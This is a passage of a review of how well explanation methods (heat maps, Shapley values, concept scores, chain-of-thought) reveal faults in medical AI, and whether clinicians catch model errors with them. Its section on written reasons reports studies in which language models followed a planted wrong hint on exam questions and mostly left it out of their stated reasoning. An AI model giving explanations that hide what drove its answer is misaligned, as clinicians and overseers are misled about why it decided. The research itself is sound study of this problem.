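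The published cases are a selected sample, so they do not establish that post hoc explanations rarely find faults. A developer who sees a strange heat map during training can fix the model quickly and has little reason to write a paper about it. Faults in models that hospitals already use attract far more attention, and outsiders usually find those by testing because companies seldom let them see inside the model. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because researchers are more likely to publish a heat map that reveals a shortcut than hundreds that missed it.

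These cases show that explanations can help find real faults, but not how often they do. A few faulty models, such as the COVID-19 models, are known to have been released after developers examined them with heat maps, but nobody knows how many others were. Without that number, researchers can't use the cases to estimate *d*, the chance that a study of explanations finds a defect, and the decision to delay a tool partly depends on *d*. To estimate it, they need models whose faults they know in advance, and the surest way to get those is to plant the faults themselves.

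## Whether explanation methods show what a model relies on

An explanation can look right to a doctor and still misdescribe the model, as when a heat map marks the tumour but the model relied on something else. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* uses the word plausibility for how well an explanation fits a doctor's expectations. This is separate from faithfulness, which is how well the explanation fits what the model relied on. The heat map that marked a patient's eyeball was implausible, but it may well have been faithful.

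To test whether an explanation reflects what a model relies on, researchers alter the model, its training data or the image, then check whether the explanation changes as it should. Medical researchers have rarely done this. One review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one of those formally measured their quality.

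### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is among the most common ways to make a heat map. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to a convolutional network that reads chest X-rays. The network reduces an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 squares. For each square it holds 1,024 numbers, one for each visual pattern it has learned, recording how strongly that pattern is present there. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

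1. For one finding, such as pneumonia, calculate how much the model's score would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. Averaging this over the grid gives each pattern a weight.
2. In each square, multiply the strength of every pattern by its weight and add up the results.
3. Replace negative totals with zero.
4. Stretch the grid over the X-ray and colour it.

In symbols, the value of the map at row *u* and column *v* is

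$$L(u,v)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big), \qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(u,v)}$$

where *z* is the model's score for the finding, *A<sub>k</sub>* is the strength of pattern *k*, *α<sub>k</sub>* is its weight, and *H* and *W* are the numbers of rows and columns.

The sum in step 2 hides which patterns mattered. Suppose cloudiness has a weight of 2 and a fragment of lettering has a weight of 5. A square with a cloudiness of 5 and no lettering gets the same colour as a square with lettering of 2 and no cloudiness, because both total 10. Step 3 also discards evidence against the finding. Each square covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule.

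In a network of this design, the values in the map before step 3 add up to the model's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map rearranges the score and provides no independent evidence for it. When the network gives a wrong answer a high score, the map shows the evidence for that answer as brightly as it would for a right one.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

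SHAP is a common explanation method for models that use health records. It is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP similarly divides the difference between a patient's score and the average score among the facts in the patient's record.

Suppose a sepsis model gives a score of 50 to a patient with low blood pressure and a fast heart rate. To find out what the score would be without a fact, the software substitutes values from other patients and averages the results:

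| Facts known about the patient | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Low blood pressure | 20 |
| Fast heart rate | 16 |
| Both | 50 |

The software has to divide 40 points between blood pressure and heart rate. If it adds blood pressure first, blood pressure contributes 10 points and heart rate contributes 30. If it adds heart rate first, heart rate contributes 6 and blood pressure contributes 34. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 22 for blood pressure and 18 for heart rate.

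With *n* facts, the value for fact *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where *S* runs over every set of the other facts, |*S*| is the number of facts in the set, and *v* is the average score when the software knows only those facts. Twenty facts form more than a million sets, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

The list shows a doctor contributions of 22 and 18 points, but not how the two facts combine. Alone, they add 10 and 6 points, and the other 24 appear only when the patient has both. Without the heart rate contribution, the score would therefore fall by 30 points, not the 18 a doctor might expect from the list. Caruana's additive models avoid this problem by displaying a pair's joint effect separately.

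Shapley values can also give credit to a fact that the model ignores. Suppose another model uses only heart rate, scoring 50 if it is fast and 10 if it is not. Half of the hospital's patients have both a fast heart rate and low blood pressure, and half have neither. The average score is 30, so for a patient with both signs, the method divides 20 points between them. One version of the method fills in an unknown heart rate from patients with the same blood pressure. Either sign alone then raises the expected score to 50, so each receives 10 points. Another version fills it in from all patients and correctly gives all 20 points to heart rate, but it has to score imaginary patients with low blood pressure and a normal heart rate, a combination absent from the training data. An auditor checking whether a model uses a patient's race could therefore get different answers from two versions of the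 same method.

### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a simple test of whether a heat map depends on the model at all. The test takes a network trained on photographs and replaces its learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

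Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels, hardly did. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the numbers changed, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. In networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the images.

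A method that fails this test cannot show what a network has learned. Passing the test doesn't establish that a method is accurate, because its map can change with the network's weights and still mark the wrong place.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the scrambling test on chest X-rays and ran three other tests. None of the eight methods passed all four. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test, and this time Guided Backpropagation did too, so a method's result can depend on the images and the measure of similarity. XRAI, which was best at marking the disease, failed the scrambling test because its maps for a fully scrambled network stayed more like the originals than maps of two different patients usually are to each other.

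Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared their maps. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, where 1 means identical. They count this against the methods, but two equally accurate networks may have learned to rely on different things, and faithful maps should then differ.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Another common test is to compare the map with the area a radiologist marked as diseased. Arun and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the marked area without covering much else. As a minimal baseline, they averaged all the marked areas in their development data into one map and used that same map for every patient. This fixed map scored 0.142 for collapsed lungs and 0.465 for pneumonia. XRAI was the only method that clearly beat it, with 0.224 and 0.519. Networks trained specifically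 to locate the disease scored 0.404 and 0.596.

Recent tests have found similar weaknesses. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area on X-rays from Stanford. It did in 57.5% of cases with the convolutional network and in 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches. A separate group of radiologists who marked the same X-rays hit the area in 88.8%. Results varied greatly by disease. In other hospitals' images, the convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time and thickening of the lung's lining 5.3% of the time. On mammograms, Grad-CAM hit the lesion 41% of the time, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*.

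Even when a heat map marks the right place, it may reveal little about the model, since the heart is in much the same place in everyone. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, controlled for this by taking the box that each heat map produced and moving it, for example to the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box was right every time. In one dataset, Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the seven other findings. In a second dataset, they did so on two of eight. Three radiologists beat the moved boxes on between four and seven findings, so it was possible to pass the test.

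All these comparisons measure plausibility, so if a model diagnoses pneumonia from a side marker, a faithful map will highlight the marker and score zero. Qiu also built a new kind of map by combining the classifier's heat map with a second network's map of unusual-looking areas. It matched radiologists' boxes better than Grad-CAM on a strict measure of overlap. But when Qiu covered parts of the image to see which changed the classifier's score, the new map was the least faithful of the three methods compared. This is unsurprising, since half of its information came from a network that had no part in the diagnosis.

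### Whether a heat map can flag a wrong answer

A map that matches neither the radiologist nor the model perfectly could still be useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions by each of their two networks, at the American hospital that supplied the training data, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

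For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest, as opposed to the shoulders, lettering or background. They combined this with the network's confidence to predict which reported findings were wrong. Adding the heat map raised the prediction's AUROC by no more than 0.011 at any site, and lowered it by 0.023 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital adjusted predictions in the wrong direction at the other.

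The convolutional network's confidence was a modest guide to which of its findings were wrong, but a more useful one than how closely its maps centred on the chest. In Hanoi, 56.6% of its reported findings were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% in the most confident half of findings, compared with 50.3% in the half with the most chest-centred maps. Two other explanation methods, including SHAP, led to the same conclusion.

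These results are strong evidence against using heat maps to flag individual errors automatically. They are weaker evidence about whether radiologists could catch errors with the maps, because radiologists look at more than whether a map falls on the chest, and the researchers did not ask any to read the maps. The results also don't settle whether heat maps can reveal a systematic fault, which an auditor would look for by comparing many images.

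### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training images so that they would know what an explanation should reveal. In one experiment, networks estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background, and they repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the planted signal to other images switched its answer to the class paired with that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

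When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps for a sound network, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor could easily mistake a sound network for a faulty one. No method reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers then made maps from X-rays without the tag, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know about it and has no tagged images. They conclude that the maps gave no sign of the fault, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty network's maps and the sound network's was only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' own rule of thumb counts as weak resemblance. However, an auditor usually has only one network, and Arun and colleagues found that maps from two networks trained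 in the same way can differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common score for comparing them.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. Some participants were told that it might use irrelevant signals. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

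| Explanation shown | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty network. The researchers call the methods ineffective for anyone who doesn't know what to look for, which is fair if the aim is to stop a bad model. However, unwarned people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. A rating of 3 won't block a release, but it might lead someone to run another test.

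### Reading a network's internal features

Concept scores come from a method called TCAV, which analyzes the network's internal values rather than the image. An auditor collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that don't. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the internal values that separates the two groups. The concept score is the share of cases in which moving the values in that direction raises the network's output for a given diagnosis.

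Unlike a heat map, a concept score can distinguish a tag from the bone beneath it, but only if the auditor thinks to test for the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores for the faulty and sound networks were indistinguishable. TCAV also detected the blur poorly, even when they tested for it directly.

Sparse autoencoders remove part of this difficulty because they produce a list of features without anyone naming them in advance. Ahsan and Wallace used this method to look for racial bias in a language model, but they already suspected the bias they found. A planted fault that the auditors didn't know about would be a better test.

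### When a missed fault is worse than no explanation

Suppose that 20 of every 100 clinical models have a hidden defect, that explanations look suspicious for 30% of the defective models and 10% of the sound ones, and that external validation would catch 70% of the defects.

If developers rely on validation alone, 6 defective models reach patients, compared with 14 if they skip validation whenever an explanation raises no suspicion. Such an explanation lowers the chance of a defect only from 20% to about 16%. Without explanations, the developers would have had no reason to skip validation, which is the better test.

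Defenders of explanations can cite the same figures. If the developers validate every model and also examine explanations, and the two methods miss defects independently, about 4 defective models go undetected instead of 6. The explanations produce 14 leads, 6 of which point to real defects. An auditor can check a lead by covering or swapping the suspicious feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

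The defence holds as long as explanations look suspicious more often for defective models than for sound ones. This is true of the invented rates of 30% and 10%, but the maps that highlighted an unused tag show that it may not be true in practice. If the two rates were equal, following the leads would be no better than choosing models at random. Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors who suspect a visible shortcut to make maps from images that contain it, for the diagnosis they think it affects, but this doesn't help auditors who have no suspicion to begin with.

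### Written reasons from language models

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text could determine the answer, because the model generates each word from the words before it, or it could be a plausible justification for an answer that something else determined. Checking whether the reasoning is medically correct cannot show which is true. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be correct and complete without having caused the answer, so researchers have to intervene and see what changes.

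Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a hint to 100 medical exam questions, telling the model that a particular wrong option was correct. They tested three commercial models, all since replaced by newer ones:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
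| Mentioned the hint in the explanation | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

It may be reasonable for a model to follow a hint, which could have come from someone who knows the answer, but leaving the hint out of the explanation is a problem. If a referring doctor's note suggests the wrong diagnosis, a model could adopt it and give medical reasons that look like an independent second opinion. Claude mentioned the hint more often but was no less likely to follow it.

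The wording of the hint probably affects such figures. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests general reasoning models with six kinds of misleading hint, notes that more explicit hints may make models follow them and mention them more often. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly, but the missing influence may be the only one that matters to a doctor who needs to know why the answer is wrong.

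In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning. They then blanked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, which they read as a sign that the stated reasons often weren't the real ones. However, exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use a clue and still give the same answer without it. The researchers accept that deleting one part at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

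Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, edited the reasoning written by two medical models that answer questions about scans, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They changed one clinical detail, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and made the model continue from the altered text as if the text were its own. On questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, LLaVA-Med switched to the answer that the altered text implied in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. When the researchers presented the same text as outside evidence, the rates were 33.3% for LLaVA-Med and 55.9% for MedGemma. Changes between left and right had the least effect in both models, which is worrying in medicine.

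The written reasoning therefore influences the answer in these models, at least in most cases. This is compatible with the hint results. A hint can lead a model to write reasons for option B, and those reasons can then lead it to choose B. Altering the reasons would change the answer, so the model would pass Bhowal and colleagues' test even though its explanation never mentions the hint.

Doctors may not see a model's full chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that products often display a summary instead, which a smaller model may have written. The summary can misdescribe the chain of thought, which can itself misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking a model to explain its answers at all. A less drastic response is to treat the reasons as medical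 claims and check them against the patient's record, which can expose a wrong diagnosis even when the model didn't use those reasons to reach it.

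## Whether heat maps, feature lists and similar cases help clinicians catch errors

At the bedside, an explanation protects a patient only if the clinician reads it, recognises that the model is wrong and overrides the model. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to include known errors in the advice they give clinicians, with and without explanations.

### Heat maps of a biased model

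*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest test so far. In an online study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to have caused the failure. They assessed two patients without the model and six with its ratings for the three diseases.

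For three of those six patients, the ratings came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased model's maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as low-density bones, which are common in old age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these maps to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

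Working alone, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The model's ratings changed this by the following number of percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the loss caused by the biased model by 2.3 points before rounding, but the interval for that difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps may therefore have helped modestly, but they did not fully offset the loss, because even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians with heat maps did 4.9 points worse than with no model. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss without heat maps came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did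 not have, and the maps did little to correct this.

The same figures imply a rough limit on how often such a model can give biased advice and still improve average accuracy. If a share *q* of patients get biased advice, the average change in accuracy without heat maps is 2.9(1 − *q*) − 11.3*q* points, which is positive only if *q* is below about 20%. With heat maps the limit rises to about 33%, but the four estimates are uncertain enough that the two limits may not really differ.

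The experiment has limits. Jabbour and colleagues compared cases with and without the model instead of recording answers before and after the advice on each case, so their results don't give a resistance rate. The participants were also younger than average, and none of them had a real patient to examine.

### Experiments in which all the advice was right

Annotations on X-rays looked more useful in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 222 physicians a diagnosis for each X-ray, sometimes with marks showing where the disease was visible. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine were right 5.66% more often with the marks. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which could be chance, although results on one unusually hard case suggested that they may also benefit when the disease is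 difficult to see.

But every diagnosis that Gaube and colleagues supplied was correct, so anything that made physicians more willing to agree would have raised their accuracy. The experiment could not show whether the same marks would have made them agree with a wrong diagnosis.

The marks were also not explanations of a model in the usual sense, because they showed physicians where the disease was, whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI system or to a radiologist. A heat map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, and the disease may be elsewhere. The result is good evidence that marking a lesion helps non-specialists see it, but it provides little evidence about heat maps like those Jabbour and colleagues tested.

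### Melanoma, brain tumours and similar cases

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model meant to answer the complaint that a heat map shows where a model looked but not why it reached its diagnosis. The model looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The display names the features and outlines where the model found them. In three phases, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions without help, then with the model's diagnosis, then with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

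Average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when clinicians saw the model's diagnosis. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. That difference could also be due to chance, but agreement would be expected to fall if explanations helped clinicians catch errors. With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%.

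A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 lesions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of advice without explanations. That figure doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice. Their eyes fixed on more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that they worked harder on those cases.

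*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment in which a heat map added even less. When 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

Showing similar cases seems a more natural form of explanation, since doctors already learn by comparing patients. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, with clinicians estimating the age of a fetus from images. Their model compares parts of a new image with prototypes, as Rudin's networks do with images of birds. The comparisons made clinicians more confident without changing how much they relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse with them than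 without. An average across clinicians could hide this variation, and a hospital would struggle to predict which clinicians would do worse.

### Feature lists

Most of the evidence on feature lists comes from people who are not clinicians. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reviews several such experiments. In one, SHAP values for a model that predicted people's incomes had no significant effect on participants' trust or behaviour. In another, on sales forecasts, SHAP values improved decisions. These tasks do not resemble a consultation, and the results do not show whether a doctor who reads "low blood pressure, +22" would notice that the model had not accounted for a recent operation.

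Scrambling a feature list can show whether clinicians use its content or are merely reassured by its presence. If they respond to a scrambled list as they do to the real one, the list cannot be helping them find errors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in 10 cases without telling the clinicians, who were choosing insulin doses. Ten cases are too few for a firm answer, but a larger version would be easy to add to almost any study of feature lists.

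### More detail about breast images

Adding detail to a model's explanations did not consistently raise clinicians' trust or accuracy in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024). In the study, 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images in sets of ten. They had no help with the first set. With the second they saw the diagnosis of a model that was 81% accurate, and later sets added, in turn, its probability for each possible diagnosis, the location of the suspected tumour, and areas of high and low confidence within that location. Everyone saw the sets in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have hidden an effect.

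The 2025 paper on this experiment states that high confidence scores made clinicians rely too much on the model, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Compared with images shown without a score, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower when the model was at least 90% confident, which the paper reports as significant (*p* = 0.020). It was 8.7 points lower when the model was less confident, which the paper reports as not significant (*p* = 0.675). If these figures are correct, the first estimate is about 30 times as precise as the second, although both come from the same 28 people.

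The paper's estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise for trust, agreement and reading time. The accuracy estimates would be too if the two *p*-values were swapped, so a copying error is the most likely explanation. If so, accuracy fell when the model was unsure, perhaps because those images were difficult for everyone, and the result does not support the claim about over-reliance.

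### Marks on brain scans

The largest body of evidence that visual explanations help comes from a study of bleeding in the brain. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from 10 countries to read 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once alone, once with the model's prediction, and once with the prediction and marks on the scan. The Lancet Digital Health has since published the study. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, and that the model's advice was right for 80% of the scans.

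Participants lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. Marks on the scan made them less likely to ignore correct advice, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This benefits patients with a bleed that a tired doctor might dismiss, but the benefit comes from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice. Gaube and colleagues conclude that hospitals need remedies beyond current explanation methods.

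The finding about which mistake does more harm depends partly on the mix of cases. If the advice is right for 80% of 50 scans, a participant has 40 chances to reject correct advice and 10 to accept wrong advice. A participant who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice would make four errors of each kind, despite handling wrong advice much worse.

Yesil's main result is that correct advice with marks raised the odds of a right diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no advice. A reader who was right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice. The factor of 1.84 therefore combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the marks, and it leaves out the scans for which the advice was wrong.

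*Calibrating Reliance* also supports the concern about ignored advice. In its simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, advice raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Participants relied on it appropriately in well under half of cases, and disregarding useful advice was the more common and more damaging failure. Explanations that increase acceptance could help in such a setting. But a hospital that wants clinicians to catch the model's errors needs something that increases acceptance only of correct advice, and none of these experiments has demonstrated that in clinicians.

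### Why clinicians miss what a heat map shows

To use the heat map of a biased model, a clinician has to notice that the map highlights the bones, know that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, work out that the model may be responding to age, and decide how far to discount its rating. The last step is difficult because an 85-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia, even if the model's rating has a poor basis.

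Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps also often miss the diseased area, so clinicians who have seen many odd maps have some reason to stop paying attention to them.

A heat map can carry information about a model's errors and still help a clinician only slightly. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and its map looks odd for 40% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. That makes 46 odd maps, and the model is right in 32 of those cases. If the clinician ignored the model whenever the map looked odd, and was right 73% of the time on her own, she would get about 34 of the 46 right, two more than the model.

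A lack of relevant training may explain part of the failure. The participants in Jabbour's experiment were hospital generalists, and The Hospitalist notes that other clinicians might have understood the maps better. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely used dermoscopy lost the most. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a dermatology experiment in which clinical training made people much less vulnerable to wrong answers with persuasive explanations.

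General AI training is probably not enough to help clinicians catch errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned worse than those who received sound ones. The trial tested written advice, so it is only indirect evidence about heat maps. A course in which doctors practised on faulty heat maps and then learned which ones had misled them would be a fairer test of training.

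Time pressure is a less likely explanation for the experimental results, because people doing an online survey can usually look at a heat map for as long as they like. On a ward, time pressure would make errors harder to catch. Explanations also do not seem to save much time. On the brain scans, correct advice with marks saved less than two seconds per case compared with no advice, a difference that could be due to chance. In the breast study, clinicians reported more stress when they saw probabilities and the tumour's location than when they saw the diagnosis alone.

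### What physicians learn from outcomes

Clinicians who cannot spot a fault from an explanation might still learn from experience that a model is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

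The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. The drug helped in the first experiment and did nothing in the second. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
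|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians believed the labels and acted on them, and in the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was in the first experiment only, and their answers did not predict how they treated patients.

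A label can look true because physicians acted on it. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "barely sensitive" ones. This difference arose because more patients in the first group had received the drug, but a physician who only remembered who got better would think it confirmed the classification. To discover the fault, she had to compare recovery among treated patients in each group. She would also have left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much about recovery without the drug. The asthma patients in the pneumonia data posed the same kind of problem.

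Vinas and colleagues did not show anyone an explanation, so their experiments don't test whether one would have helped. They also point out that the physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the classification. Following the classification at first was reasonable, but the final ratings are harder to excuse because the physicians gave them after seeing 60 outcomes.

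The experiment is fairly strong evidence against relying on doctors to notice a systematic fault. In practice, outcomes arrive later than in the experiment, other treatments affect them, and a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went home. The hospital, rather than individual doctors, therefore has to collect the outcomes and compare the rates. The experiment is weaker evidence about single errors in familiar diseases, where a doctor can compare the output with the patient.

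### Telling clinicians how often the model has been right

A hospital that collects those rates could show them to clinicians in place of an explanation. Next to a high pneumonia rating for an 85-year-old, the screen might show that 45% of such ratings had been right in patients over 80. The clinician would not have to interpret an image or guess what the model was doing. Model cards contain similar information, but here it would be specific to the patient and visible when the clinician needs it.

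Suppose a clinician is right about 73% of patients whatever their age, while a model is right about 85% of patients under 80 but only 45% of those over 80, who make up 30% of the total. If she always follows the model, she is still right 73% of the time, so the model appears to add nothing. If she knows its accuracy for each age group, she can follow it for the younger patients and decide alone for the older ones, which makes her right about 81% of the time. The figures don't identify individual errors, but they help because the model's errors are concentrated in a group she can recognise.

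Very few studies have tested whether these explanations help clinicians catch errors. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of radiologists reading prostate scans, notes that very few experiments examine how AI assistance affects experts in real clinical decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a survey of people it calls stakeholders, in which one group saw the algorithm's performance figures. All the advice was correct, as in Gaube's X-ray experiment, so the survey could not show whether performance figures help anyone reject a mistake.

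There is more evidence about a model's own confidence than about its record on similar patients. A record of being right for 45% of similar patients comes from checking earlier outputs against what happened, whereas a confidence of 95% is itself part of the model's output and can be wrong. The biased pneumonia model, for example, could give very high confidence for every patient over 80.

Clinicians have reacted inconsistently to confidence scores. When the scores were low, the 28 clinicians in the breast study trusted the model slightly less, agreed with it slightly less often and took longer over the image. A designer would want roughly this behaviour, although the images may just have been harder. The 116 clinicians in the melanoma study also saw the model's certainty in the final phase, but their average trust was 6.95 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was not.

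Results from outside medicine are somewhat more encouraging. Rezaeian and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots who saw continually updated confidence information were less likely to follow an automated system blindly. They also cite research in which feedback about outcomes improved performance more reliably than explanations did. The physicians in Vinas's experiments received feedback after every patient and learned little from it, but they had to calculate the rates in their heads. A display that did the calculation for them might work better. Researchers could test this by adding a third group of clinicians to Jabbour's design, who would see the biased model's past accuracy by age instead of its heat maps.

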